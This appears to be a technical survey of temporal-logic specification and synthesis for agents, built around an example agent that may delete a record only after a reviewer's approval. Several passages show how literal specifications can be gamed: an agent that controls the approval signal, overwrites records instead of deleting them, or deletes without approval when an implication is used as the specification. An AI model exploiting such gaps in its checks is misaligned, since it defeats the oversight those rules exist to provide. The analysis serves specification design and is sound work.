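In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) carry out the split on deterministic Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that accept a behaviour if they pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For the deletion task, the machine's states record whether there is an unused approval and whether a deletion has happened. The accepting states are those where a deletion has happened, and the machine has no transition for a deletion without an unused approval.

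To build the safety part, one removes the states that cannot lead to an accepting state (there are none here) and makes all the others accepting, which gives a machine that checks only the rule. To build the liveness part, one keeps the accepting states as they are and sends every missing move to a new accepting state that the machine never leaves. This machine accepts any behaviour with a deletion, whether or not it obeys the rule.

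The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. To prove a safety property, we look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, we look for a quantity that keeps falling until the good thing happens and cannot fall forever. A simple invariant for the rule is that the strategy *ask first* deletes only when the reviewer approved in the previous round. The goal has no suitable quantity, because a refusal leaves the agent no closer to a deletion.

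One shouldn't read too much into the word "liveness", though. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties, provided a round has at least two possible outcomes. For the deletion rule, one can take these two:

- The agent obeys the rule, or every round from some point on is ∅.
- The agent obeys the rule, or every round from some point on is {r}.

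Each is a liveness property, because any finite sequence can continue with ∅ for ever or with {r} for ever. No behaviour can do both, so a behaviour with both properties obeys the rule. Gordon Plotkin, who had suggested the topology, was unhappy with the definition of liveness because an intersection of liveness properties need not be a liveness property.

As with bad prefixes, liveness does not depend on which player would have to bring about the good continuation. For example, "approval infinitely often" is a liveness property even though the agent controls no approvals.

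### Four ways to quantify over prefixes

The class of liveness properties includes both a single deletion and an endless series of approvals. Manna and Pnueli wanted a finer classification, partly as a checklist for designers who might leave out a requirement. Their example of an incomplete specification has only the rule that two processes must never be in their critical sections at the same time. A program can satisfy this rule by never letting either process in, much as the idle agent satisfies the deletion rule.

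They classify properties by how many prefixes must satisfy a condition φ:

| Class | Prefixes that satisfy φ | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | ∀φ | ∀¬d: never delete |
| Reachability | at least one | ∃φ | ∃d: delete at some time |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | ∀∃φ | ∀∃a: approve infinitely often |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | ∃∀φ | ∃∀¬d: eventually stop deleting |

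The notation ∀∃φ means that for every prefix there is a longer one that satisfies φ, and ∃∀φ means that there is a prefix such that every longer one satisfies φ. The complement of a recurrence property is a persistence property, because ¬∀∃φ = ∃∀¬φ.

An **obligation property** is a Boolean combination of safety and reachability properties. The deletion task is one, and so is "if the agent ever makes a request, it deletes at some time", written ∀¬r ∨ ∃d. Manna and Pnueli chose the name because of conditional requirements like this one. The formula doesn't fix the order, so a deletion before the request also satisfies it.

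Obligation properties have a useful feature: one can keep a running verdict on them that eventually stops changing. In the formula, replace each ∀φ by Hφ ("φ so far") and each ∃φ by Oφ ("φ at least once"). For the deletion task this gives

χ = H(d → Y(¬d S a)) ∧ Od,

which is true of a prefix if the agent has deleted and has broken no rule so far. As a behaviour goes on, Hφ can change only from true to false and Oφ only from false to true. A combination of k such parts can therefore change at most k times, and its final value is the correct verdict on the whole behaviour. For the deletion task, the verdict can become true at the first lawful deletion and false again at a later breach, and then it stays false.

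Since χ eventually stops changing, it is true of infinitely many prefixes exactly when it is true of all but finitely many. The task is therefore both ∀∃χ and ∃∀χ. By the same argument, every obligation property is both a recurrence and a persistence property. Manna and Pnueli note that the converse also holds.

"Every request is eventually approved" is beyond this class. A request is pending if the reviewer has not approved in the same round or since, so the formula for a pending request is ¬a S (r ∧ ¬a). If some request is never approved, a request is pending in every round from then on. Conversely, if a request is pending in every round from some point on, the reviewer never approves again, and at least one request goes unanswered. The requirement is therefore

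∀∃¬(¬a S (r ∧ ¬a)),

which means that infinitely many prefixes end with no pending request. This is a recurrence property.

Suppose the requirement were a persistence property, equal to ∃∀ψ for some ψ. Let the agent make a request in every round while the reviewer refuses. If this went on for ever, it would violate the requirement, so ψ must be false at some point. After that point, let the reviewer approve once and then go back to refusing. By the same reasoning, ψ must be false again later, and the reviewer can then approve again. Repeating this for ever gives a behaviour in which every request is eventually approved but ψ is false infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. So the requirement is not a persistence property. It is therefore not an obligation property either, and no running verdict of the kind above exists for it.

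*Reactivity* properties, the largest class, are the Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties. Manna and Pnueli show how much the choice of class matters with five versions of the idea that a system responds to requests. In terms of the reviewer, where an approval in the same round counts as a response, they are:

| Requirement | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent makes a request in round 1, an approval comes at some time | ∃(O(r ∧ ¬Y true) → a) | reachability |
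| If there is ever a request, an approval follows the first one | ∀¬r ∨ ∃(a ∧ Or) | obligation |
| An approval follows every request | ∀∃¬(¬a S (r ∧ ¬a)) | recurrence |
| After any request, the reviewer eventually approves in every round | ∃∀(Or → a) | persistence |
| If there are infinitely many requests, there are infinitely many approvals | ¬∀∃r ∨ ∀∃a | reactivity |

A designer who says "the reviewer responds to requests" could mean any of these. The last one lets the reviewer ignore any finite number of requests. Manna and Pnueli regard it as a convenient abstraction for a system that must respond eventually, with no fixed limit on how many requests that may take. They don't expect anyone to build a system that waits to see whether the requests will ever end before responding.

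### A logic with prefix quantifiers

In 2024, Aminof and colleagues introduced LTLf+, a logic whose formulas are Boolean combinations of the four quantified forms ∀φ, ∃φ, ∀∃φ and ∃∀φ, where each φ is an LTLf formula. Its companion PPLTL+ uses backward-looking formulas inside the quantifiers, like those in the deletion example. Aminof and colleagues proved that both logics express exactly the same properties as LTL. However, an LTL formula can be exponentially shorter than its PPLTL+ equivalent for some properties and exponentially longer for others.

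The direction of reading matters more here than it did for safety and reachability. LTLf formulas are read from the first round, so the reachability goal in LTLf+ is ∃Fd. The formula ∀∃Fd requires the agent to delete only once, because every longer prefix also contains that deletion. The formula that requires infinitely many deletions is ∀∃F(d ∧ last), where *last* is true only in the final round of a prefix. In PPLTL+ it is ∀∃d.

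Aminof and colleagues derived the match with LTL from earlier theorems and gave no translation. Weinhuber and colleagues published the first translation in 2026. It considers each possible combination of events that recur for ever and conditions that eventually hold for good in a behaviour. For each combination, it simplifies the LTL formula and adds conditions to check that the combination is the right one. This step can make the formula exponentially longer, but the rest of the translation takes linear time. To avoid the problem with ∀∃Fd, Weinhuber and colleagues count a prefix only if an event that began at some round first completes at the end of that prefix.

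Many specifications don't need the full logic. De Giacomo and colleagues report that obligations make up 25 of the 55 specification patterns that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected in 1998, and 13 of the 25 formulas that Somenzi and Bloem gathered from the literature in 2000. They conclude that obligations are very common in practice, which matters because the games for them are easier to solve. But about half of each list falls outside the class, and the counts don't reflect how often engineers use each pattern.

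*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) notes that testing whether an LTL formula expresses an obligation property is far from trivial in general, although every formula that does has an equivalent whose syntax makes this obvious.

### Requirements that no set of behaviours expresses

A system has a property if each of its behaviours does. Some requirements can't be stated as a condition on each behaviour separately, so no choice of quantifiers over prefixes can express them. One example is non-interference, a security policy that forbids the commands of users with high clearance from affecting what users with low clearance observe. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains that whether such a policy allows a behaviour depends on which other behaviours the system has.

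Suppose the deletion agent learns a confidential yes-or-no fact, and an outsider sees only whether the agent makes a request. An agent that always makes a request, or one that never does, reveals nothing about the fact. A third agent, which makes a request exactly when the answer is "yes", reveals the fact. Yet every behaviour of the third agent is also a behaviour of one of the first two. Any property that the first two agents both have therefore contains every behaviour of the third, so the third agent has the property too.

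Clarkson and Schneider define a **hyperproperty** as a set of sets of behaviours, which amounts to a list of the systems that a policy allows. Safety and liveness both extend to hyperproperties. A finite set of prefixes, rather than a single bad prefix, shows that a system violates a safety hyperproperty. In the example, two prefixes are enough to expose the leak, because they look the same to the outsider at first but later differ in whether the agent makes a request. When a fixed number k of prefixes is always enough, checking the policy reduces to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

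Removing some of a system's behaviours never makes it violate a property, but it can make it violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An observer learns nothing from the output, because both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. If a programmer changes the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, the change only removes behaviours, but the output now reveals the secret.

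Standard LTL refers to one behaviour at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, extends LTL to HyperLTL, which can compare behaviours because it quantifies over several at once.

A requirement on an average can be either a property or a hyperproperty. "In each run, the mean response time is under one second" is a property, because a single run can violate it. If the mean is taken over all runs instead, the requirement is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

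A limit on probability requires still more information. Suppose two agents are alike except that one deletes without approval with probability one in ten in each round, and the other with probability one in a million. Both have the same possible behaviours, so even a hyperproperty cannot distinguish them if the behaviours record only moves. Clarkson and Schneider can cover probabilistic systems only by adding information about the probabilities to the states that a behaviour records.

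## Agent tasks: what to avoid and what to accomplish

Most tasks that designers give an agent need neither comparisons between behaviours nor probabilities. In their 2025 paper, Aminof and colleagues allow a task to take one of three forms:

| Form | What the agent must do | Deletion example |
|---|---|---|
| ∃φ | accomplish something | ∃d |
| ∀φ | avoid something, or keep something true | ∀(d → Y(¬d S a)) |
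| ∃φ₁ ∧ ∀φ₂ | both | ∃d ∧ ∀(d → Y(¬d S a)) |

The rules for combining properties reduce any finite list of goals and prohibitions to the third of these forms. A conditional task such as "if the agent ever makes a request, it deletes at some time" doesn't fit any of them and needs the larger class of obligation properties.

### Three literal-minded agents

To see what each form leaves open, suppose that the agent satisfies its formula and has no other idea of what the designer wanted.

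With only the goal ∃d, the agent deletes a record in round 1. An agent could ask the reviewer first, but the reviewer may never approve, so any agent that guarantees ∃d must be prepared to break the rule. The goal also doesn't limit what happens after the first deletion, so the agent may go on to delete everything else.

If a task only forbids actions, an agent can satisfy it by doing nothing forever. A perfect safety record is therefore weak evidence that an agent is any good.

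The conjunction rules out both agents. It also rules out every other strategy unless the agent may assume something about the reviewer. This is the right result, because an agent can't guarantee a deletion that depends on someone else's consent. Even with a helpful reviewer, the conjunction permits behaviour that the designer may not want. For example, an agent satisfies it by deleting one record lawfully and then requesting approval in every round for ever.

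### Safe until the goal, or safe for ever

"Delete a record without breaking the rule" has a second, weaker reading, in which the rule applies only until the goal is reached. As a formula, this is

∃(d ∧ H(d → Y(¬d S a))),

which requires some round with a deletion by which the agent has broken no rule. Compare the two readings on the behaviour {r, a}, {d}, {d}, {d}, …, in which the agent gets one approval and then deletes in every round. Its two-round prefix satisfies the formula inside ∃, so it completes the weaker task, and no later deletion can change that. It fails the conjunction in round 3.

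A designer can easily write the weaker version by accident. In LTLf, the operator G ("always") applies only up to the end of the prefix, so ∃(Gφ ∧ Fd) requires φ only up to some point after the first deletion. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) includes a test problem of this form, in which an agent drives between locations and its goal includes always having sound tyres when it moves. But a strategy wins if every behaviour it produces has some prefix that satisfies the goal, so the tyre condition lapses once the agent has made its visits.

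The usual defence is that the agent stops when it succeeds. For example, the strategies in *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) end with a special "done" action. This defence works in the deletion example because the empty move never breaks the rule. We can therefore turn any strategy for the weaker task into one for the conjunction by making the agent do nothing after its first deletion.

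Stopping after success doesn't keep the agent safe if inaction can break a rule. Suppose the agent must also acknowledge each approval in the following round. If the reviewer approves again after the deletion, an agent that has stopped will not acknowledge it. An agent can also succeed in a way that makes a later breach unavoidable. A drone that must never land outside its base might reach its target with too little charge to fly back, although it has broken no rule at that point. The strategy has to allow for the return flight only if the specification requires both reaching the target and obeying the rule at all times, including after success.

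### Achievement and maintenance

In agent theory, Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne distinguish achievement tasks, in which an agent must bring about some state of affairs, from maintenance tasks, in which it must preserve one. These correspond to the first two forms, ∃φ and ∀φ, which are more general because φ can depend on the whole history.

"Maintain" is ambiguous, though. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to work out where it is from landmarks. The task could mean that the robot must find its position and then never lose track of it, which is a persistence property (∃∀φ), or only that it must find its position again and again, which is a recurrence property (∀∃φ). The plain safety property ∀φ would be wrong, because the robot doesn't know its position at the start and would fail in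 round 1.

Agent programming had a related problem, because the word "goal" had two meanings. As de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues explain in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, earlier agent programming languages treated a goal as a plan, or sequence of actions. Logicians meant a *declarative* goal, a description of the situation the agent should reach. The difference matters when a plan goes wrong, because a declarative goal still applies even if the planned steps may not.

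The GOAL language gives each agent a store of beliefs and a store of goals, and an agent can't have a goal that it already believes to be true. This suits achievement tasks, because a goal disappears once the agent believes it has achieved it, but it doesn't suit maintenance tasks. "Every deletion so far had an approval" is true before the agent has done anything, so an agent that knows this can't adopt it as a goal. The language also ties success to belief, so an agent that wrongly thinks it has deleted a record will stop trying.

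GOAL allows an agent to have conflicting goals. An agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema without having the goal of being in both places at once. The two goals have the form ∃φ ∧ ∃ψ rather than ∃(φ ∧ ψ), so the agent can achieve them by visiting one place after the other.

### Goals that conflict

Some goals conflict even when the agent has unlimited time. Suppose that the deletion agent should meet three conditions by the time it stops:

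- A: it has deleted a record.
- B: it has broken no rule so far.
- C: it has made a request.

As before, the agent can't guarantee both A and B. An ordinary synthesis algorithm would report only that the task is impossible. Weinhuber and colleagues instead compute every set of goals that the agent can guarantee together, and then a strategy for a *maximal* set, one to which no further goal can be added. Here the maximal sets are {A, C} and {B, C}.

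Finding these sets by testing them one by one can take up to 2ⁿ tests for n goals. Weinhuber and colleagues add one yes-or-no variable per goal and solve for all the subsets in a single computation. They report speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude. Among the instances they list individually, the hundredfold speed-up is on a problem with 16 states, which the older method solved in about a hundredth of a second. On a robot navigation problem with 17 goals and about 100 million states, the time falls from 47 minutes to 17.

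The main worry for someone who wants a safe agent is that the method treats all goals alike. Weinhuber and colleagues leave weights to future work, so the method doesn't rank {B, C} above {A, C}. If it picks {A, C}, the agent makes a request and then deletes whether or not the reviewer approves. A prohibition therefore shouldn't be listed among goals that an algorithm may trade against one another. Weinhuber and colleagues mention an earlier method by Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu that separates hard requirements, which must always hold, from soft ones, which may be violated. With the deletion rule as a hard requirement, the agent in this example could guarantee only the request.

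### Goals that arrive during execution

Users often give an agent a new goal while it is still working on an old one. De Giacomo and colleagues then require the agent's new strategy to meet the old goal, counting everything that has happened since the start, and the new goal, counting only what happens after it arrives. If the agent deleted a record in round 2 and the goal "delete a record" arrives in round 3, the earlier deletion doesn't count. If the deletion rule arrives late and the same convention applies, earlier approvals don't count, and the agent must ask for approval again.

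The agent keeps a finite automaton for each goal and updates its state each round, so a new goal requires only one new automaton. In a test where the agent looks after a single plant, this version added all 30 goals within an hour, at about 9 seconds each on average. A version that rewrote the old formulas each time added 19, at about 155 seconds each. Neither version could add any goals in the test with a nine-bit counter.

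The method detects when old and new goals conflict, but De Giacomo and colleagues do not say which goal should take priority. The definition also creates a safety problem if the original goal was the weaker one above, to delete once and break no rule up to then. Suppose the agent has met that goal with {r, a}, {d}, and a user now asks for another deletion. Under the definition, the old goal is already met and requires nothing further, so the agent may delete at once without approval.

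The algorithm, however, finds a conflict where the definition has none, because it searches for a single moment at which both goals hold. The old goal holds at a later moment only if the agent has still broken no rule, so the agent would need a second approval, which the reviewer may refuse. The paper's theorem that the algorithm finds a strategy whenever one exists is correct for goals that stay met once they are met, like "delete at some time", but not for goals like this one. A rule of the form ∀φ would clearly still apply after the first success, but the method covers only goals of the form ∃φ.

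### Properties for agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model usually gets its task in plain language, and software around the model decides which tools it may use. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) write formal requirements for that software. Their formal model has a host agent, which splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands them to tools or other agents. It also defines the states that each sub-task passes through. They list 16 properties for the host and 14 for the sub-tasks.

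They name two logics, LTL and computation tree logic (CTL). CTL adds A ("on every behaviour from here") and E ("on some behaviour from here") to the temporal operators. Four of the properties, with shorter names for the conditions, show the range:

| Requirement | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The host uses a tool or agent only if it has passed validation | AG(use → validated) | safety |
| A sub-task becomes completed only from the state "in progress" | AG(completed → previously in progress) | safety |
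| Every user prompt eventually gets a response | AG(prompt → AF response) | recurrence |
| The host can reach a state in which it replies | EF response | not a property of single behaviours |

Allegrini and colleagues call the last kind "reachability". This is a common name for it, but it differs from reachability as defined here. EF requires only that success is possible, so an agent that could reply but never does would satisfy it. Like non-interference, EF depends on which other behaviours the system has. Their written requirement is that a reply is *always* possible, which is AG EF, but their formula is EF, which requires this only at the start.

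Some of the other properties are weaker than they look. One requires the host to respond to the user only after it has invoked every sub-task, so a host that starts all the sub-tasks and replies before any of them has produced a result still complies. Two more require that calls to outside agents and tools eventually get a response, which the host can't guarantee. These two are assumptions about the environment, and the paper calls them an assumption at one point.

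Allegrini and colleagues do not report testing any of the 30 properties. In their case study, they argue in prose that the properties would block certain attacks, and they leave deriving models from real code and checking them to future work. They provide a list of requirements that someone could check. They also assume that the validation module, which decides whether "validated" is true, works correctly.

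### What the atomic conditions measure

That assumption leads to the main objection to such specifications, which is that a formula constrains only what its atomic conditions measure. The deletion rule refers to two facts, a and d. If a system sets a to true whenever the word "approved" appears in a chat, anyone who can write in the chat can approve a deletion. If d records only the database's delete command, an agent can overwrite every record with blanks without breaking the rule. Because a doesn't identify a record, approval to delete one record also permits deleting another.

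The most awkward case is an agent that can produce approvals itself. Suppose the reviewer approves by clicking a button on a web page and the agent can open the same page. The agent then controls the fact a. The formula for the full task hasn't changed, but the agent can now satisfy it easily by playing {a} in round 1, {d} in round 2 and nothing afterwards. A synthesis algorithm would find this strategy and prove, correctly, that it enforces the task. The division of facts between the two players is therefore part of the specification, and an error in that division can do as much damage as an error in the formula.

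One reply is that any way of instructing an agent has this problem, and that a formula at least limits it. The rule depends on exactly two facts, so the designer knows what to secure. Some of the gaps are easy to close. If each record i has its own pair of facts aᵢ and dᵢ, the rule ∀(dᵢ → Y(¬dᵢ S aᵢ)) ties each approval to one record. An approval could be a digital signature made with a key that only the reviewer holds, and d could come from a log that records every change to the data and that the agent can't edit.

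The measurement errors that matter differ between the rule and the goal. For the rule, a must never be true without a real approval, and d must never be false when the agent actually deletes a record. For the goal ∃d, d must never be true unless a record is actually gone. A task that combines the two therefore needs a measurement of d with no false positives or false negatives.

Sakçak and colleagues make precise a limit on another reply, that designers should simply choose better conditions. They compare formulas whose atomic conditions refer to the robot's true state, to its actions and observations, or to the set of states consistent with its data. In one example, a robot without sensors starts somewhere in a corridor of ten cells and has to visit cell 1, at the far left. The formula Fx₁ expresses this task in terms of true states, but no formula can express it in terms of actions and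 observations. If one robot starts in cell 1, another starts in cell 2 and both move right for ever, only the first visits cell 1, but their records of actions and observations are identical.

Conversely, some properties are easy to express in terms of observations but impossible to express in terms of states. An example is "the robot gets a wrong reading at some time" when a sensor reports the right distance but sometimes with the wrong sign.

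The same written formula can describe either the robot's true state or the states that its data leave possible. If x₁ means "as far as the robot can tell, it may be in cell 1", then after a single move to the left, cells 1 to 9 are all still possible, so Fx₁ is true even though the robot may actually be in cell 9. Similarly, "the reviewer approved" differs from "for all the agent knows, the reviewer approved".

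One solution in the corridor example is to require "at some time, nine left moves in a row" instead. Nine left moves in a row take the robot to cell 1 from anywhere, so meeting this stricter requirement guarantees the original task. The robot can detect when it has met the requirement because it concerns only the robot's own actions. A signed approval serves the same purpose in the deletion example. The system can't detect whether the reviewer understood the request and meant to consent, but it can check a signature. If the reviewer signs without reading, the agent still satisfies the formula, and changing the temporal operators can't fix this.

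### From plain language to formulas

The designer also has to get the formula right, and language models increasingly write the first draft. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), they are now the most common way to translate plain language into temporal logic, and they outperform earlier neural translators.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) measured how well six models translate real requirements into logic. They had each model translate 15 requirements from seven software documents, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. About three quarters were right. The best model, GPT 5.2, got 83% right at the first attempt, and the worst, GPT 5-mini, got 63%. Newer models have since overtaken all six, so these rates are probably out of date,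 but the kinds of mistake are worth knowing.

The worst result, 17%, was for a rule that an operator may override a system manually except under two named conditions. Models tended to write that override is permitted if neither condition holds. This formula doesn't restrict what happens when one of the conditions does hold, so it stays true when the system allows a forbidden override. The next worst, 27%, was for a rule that the person who starts a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered only the talker or only the listeners.

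The deletion rule is also a permission rule, and the same mistake would turn it round:

∀(Y(¬d S a) → d).

This requires a deletion whenever there is an unused approval and allows deletions at any other time, so an agent that deletes in every round satisfies it.

Models also defined poor atomic conditions. Some combined several events into one condition. Others defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two separate facts, which allows both to be true at once. Newcomb and Ochoa found that the formulas were often better than the wording of the conditions in them, and suggested that engineers could supply the conditions in advance.

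Many benchmarks avoid this difficulty by using placeholders. "Find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping" becomes F(p₁ ∧ Fp₂), and the translation is marked correct without p₁ being connected to anything. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing connection. Its program takes a list of the actions and objects that a system recognises, picks the action that each phrase refers to, and then picks objects of the right type. 95.5% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the correct ones, about 1.4 times the rate of the best earlier method. This step ensures that a condition refers to something in the system, such as an approval signal, but not that the signal is genuine.

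Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare for other reasons too. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tests industrial requirements, over 60% of which have at least two layers of nested logic. It leaves out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL can't express them. A requirement may also have several reasonable readings, but *LTLGuard* (2026) notes that one standard benchmark accepts only the one its expert had in mind. No algorithm can establish whether two formulas are equivalent if they use differently named conditions and have no shared model, so *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) has another language model judge the answers that don't match exactly.

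Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that developers look at a timeline of what a formula allows, as well as the model's explanation of the formula. Writing out a few example behaviours serves the same purpose. They show that the reversed deletion rule, which looks plausible as a formula, accepts {r, a}, {d}, {d}, ∅, ∅, …, in which the second deletion has no approval, and rejects {r, a}, ∅, ∅, …, in which the agent deletes nothing.

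## Assumptions about the environment

No strategy enforces the full deletion task, ∃d ∧ ∀(d → Y(¬d S a)), because the reviewer may stay silent for ever. But an agent usually has some reason to expect more of its environment than that, and a designer can state the expectation as a property. Two candidates for the reviewer are:

- *prompt approval*, ∀(Yr → (a ∨ Ya)): after every request, the reviewer approves in the same round or the next
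- *eventual approval*, ∃a: the reviewer approves at some time

Either assumption makes the task realizable, and *ask first* works under both. With prompt approval, the agent makes a request in round 1, gets approval by the end of round 2 and deletes by round 3. With eventual approval, it also succeeds, but we can't guarantee a deletion by any particular round, because for every n the assumption allows a reviewer who first approves in round n.

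Each reviewer who enforces ∃a has a deadline, because the behaviours that one strategy can produce form a safety property, and a safety property can require an approval only within a fixed number of rounds. But the agent doesn't know which reviewer it faces, so it doesn't know the deadline.

The agent also can't discover that ∃a, eventual approval, is false, because the reviewer may still approve after any prefix. If the agent makes a request in round 1 and the reviewer approves in neither of the first two rounds, that refutes only prompt approval.

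Neither ∃a nor prompt approval implies the other. If the agent never makes a request, the reviewer can satisfy prompt approval by never approving, but ∃a still requires an approval. So an agent that makes no request, waits for an approval and then deletes will succeed under ∃a but not under prompt approval. To assume that the reviewer eventually approves *if asked*, a designer needs an obligation property, ∀¬r ∨ ∃(a ∧ Or).

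### Succeeding under an assumption

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) gave the definition that most of the work below builds on. An agent strategy **enforces a task under an assumption** Env if it meets the task against every environment strategy that enforces Env. When Env contains every behaviour, this is the same as enforcing the task outright.

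In their 2025 paper, Aminof and colleagues let Env, the assumption about the environment, take the same three forms as a task. The assumption need not be about people. In one of their examples, a robot that moves from room 1 can only end up in room 1 or room 4.

By this definition, if no environment strategy enforces Env, every agent strategy enforces every task under Env, because there is no environment strategy it must succeed against. The **consistency condition** rules this out by requiring that at least one environment strategy enforces Env.

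An assumption fails the condition if the agent can break it on its own. Suppose a designer writes "the reviewer approves a request" as ∃(r ∧ a), which requires some round with both a request and an approval. The agent can break this assumption by never making a request, whatever the reviewer does, so no reviewer can enforce it.

Other failures are harder to spot. An example from *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) carries over to the reviewer. The assumption is that the reviewer approves infinitely often, but never gives a new approval while the agent still has an unused one. This sounds like a conscientious reviewer, but an agent that never deletes will leave the first approval unused for ever, so the reviewer can't meet both conditions. The paper compares such an agent to a football coach who promises a win if none of his players gets injured, and then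 injures one himself.

We can test for consistency by treating Env as the environment's task and asking whether the environment can enforce it. Bloem and colleagues consider this a rather strong condition. It rules out the conscientious reviewer, even though an agent that uses its approvals would never prevent that reviewer from complying.

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to software agents, typically built on language models, that carry out business processes. The description of the process must be consistent, and a designer can give each agent explicit assumptions about the others. In the paper's example, a traveller labels an expense claim as "customer-facing" or "internal". An expense handler aims to approve every well-documented customer-facing claim, while a manager is free to approve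 or deny internal ones. If the traveller has good documents and may assume that the handler pursues this aim, the label "customer-facing" guarantees a refund. The process cannot check whether the label is true, so the assumption that helps the traveller find a strategy can also help it avoid the manager by mislabelling an internal claim.

### Reducing the problem to an implication

Synthesis algorithms normally look for a strategy that enforces a single property, with no assumption. The usual way to use them here is to give them the implication Env → Task, which contains the behaviours that violate Env or meet the task. Aminof and colleagues justified this in 2018 with a theorem:

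*Some agent strategy enforces Task under Env if and only if some agent strategy enforces Env → Task.*

Suppose first that an agent strategy enforces Env → Task. Against an environment strategy that enforces Env, the resulting behaviour satisfies both Env and Env → Task, and therefore Task.

The other direction relies on *determinacy*, meaning that for each property considered here, either the agent can enforce it or the environment can enforce its complement. Donald Martin proved this in 1975 for a much larger class of properties. Suppose no agent strategy enforces Env → Task. Then some environment strategy enforces the complement, Env ∧ ¬Task. This strategy enforces Env, so the agent must achieve Task against it, but no agent strategy can. Hence no agent strategy enforces Task under Env.

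The proof never uses the consistency condition, so the theorem is true without it. But the theorem would then be useless, because the agent can enforce the implication by violating Env. For example, if the task is to drive a car to another city and the assumption is that the car doesn't crash, the agent can drive it into a wall. The condition guarantees that in at least one environment the agent can't violate Env and has to do the task.

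The theorem guarantees only that if a strategy of either kind exists, so does one of the other kind. Every strategy that enforces the implication also enforces the task under Env, but some strategies that enforce the task under Env do not enforce the implication. This difference has led to a dispute about what an assumption is.

### Behaviours or strategies?

The assumption "if the agent ever deletes, the reviewer approves in every round", or ∀(Od → Ha), also covers the rounds before the deletion. The reviewer can't foresee whether the agent will delete, so it can enforce the assumption only by approving in every round from the start.

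A cautious agent might do nothing in round 1, delete in round 2 if the reviewer approved in round 1, and otherwise do nothing forever. This agent enforces the deletion task under this assumption, because the only reviewer it has to consider approves in round 1. But it doesn't enforce the implication, because if the reviewer is silent in round 1, the agent never deletes, so the assumption is true and the task fails.

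A strategy that enforces the implication must eventually delete even if the reviewer never approves, because only deletion can make the assumption false. An algorithm that takes the implication as its specification must therefore return an agent that deletes without approval if the reviewer stays silent forever. What an agent should do when its assumption is false is a separate question, but few designers would choose to have it delete without approval.

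The dispute is over whether the agent must prepare for the behaviour in which the reviewer stays silent and the agent never deletes. This behaviour satisfies the assumption as written, but no reviewer who enforces the assumption can produce it. Most research in planning and reactive synthesis treats an assumption as a set of behaviours, and under that treatment the agent must prepare for this behaviour.

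Aminof and colleagues argued in 2018 that an assumption is a set of environment *strategies*, because the environment can respond only to what has happened so far. An agent that enforces the implication prepares for an environment whose moves can depend on the agent's future actions, which they consider too pessimistic. In the example, a reviewer could safely stay silent only if it knew that the agent would never delete. Sets of behaviours have the advantage that designers can write them in familiar logics, and the theorem shows that the choice doesn't affect whether an ordinary synthesis problem has a solution.

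### Proper specifications and the core

*Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly when the two views agree. The paper calls a non-empty property Env a **proper environment specification** if, for every behaviour in Env, some environment strategy that enforces Env can produce that behaviour.

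For a proper specification, the two views accept exactly the same agent strategies. Suppose an agent strategy enforces the task under Env, and take any behaviour in Env that it can produce. Some environment strategy that enforces Env can produce the same behaviour. Running the two strategies together results in this behaviour, so it satisfies the task. The agent strategy therefore enforces the implication too.

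If Env isn't proper, its **core** consists of the behaviours that environment strategies enforcing Env can produce. An agent strategy enforces the task under Env exactly when it enforces the implication from the core to the task. Here are some of their examples, with deletions, requests and approvals in place of their abstract moves:

| Assumption | Proper? | Core |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves in every round | yes | the same |
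| The reviewer approves in round 1 exactly if the agent makes a request in round 1 | yes | the same |
| If the agent ever deletes, the reviewer approves in every round | no | the reviewer approves in every round |
| The reviewer approves in round 1, or the agent deletes in some later round | no | the reviewer approves in round 1 |
| The agent makes a request in round 1 | no | empty |

The fourth assumption holds for a behaviour in which the reviewer is silent in round 1 and the agent deletes in round 5. But the reviewer can't count on that deletion, so it must approve in round 1 to enforce the assumption. The second assumption is proper only because the agent moves first in each round. If the reviewer moved first, as the environment does in the 2018 paper, it would have to guess whether a request was coming.

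A history is *pending* if the environment can no longer guarantee Env on its own but could still satisfy it with the agent's help. A non-empty property is proper exactly when it has no pending histories. For the assumption "if the agent ever deletes, the reviewer approves in every round", the history ∅ is pending because, after this one silent round, the assumption can hold only if the agent never deletes.

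Prompt approval and eventual approval (∃a) both pass this test. If the reviewer hasn't yet broken prompt approval, approving in every round from then on guarantees it. The reviewer can guarantee eventual approval at any time by approving once. For a formula in linear temporal logic, the test takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as synthesis does.

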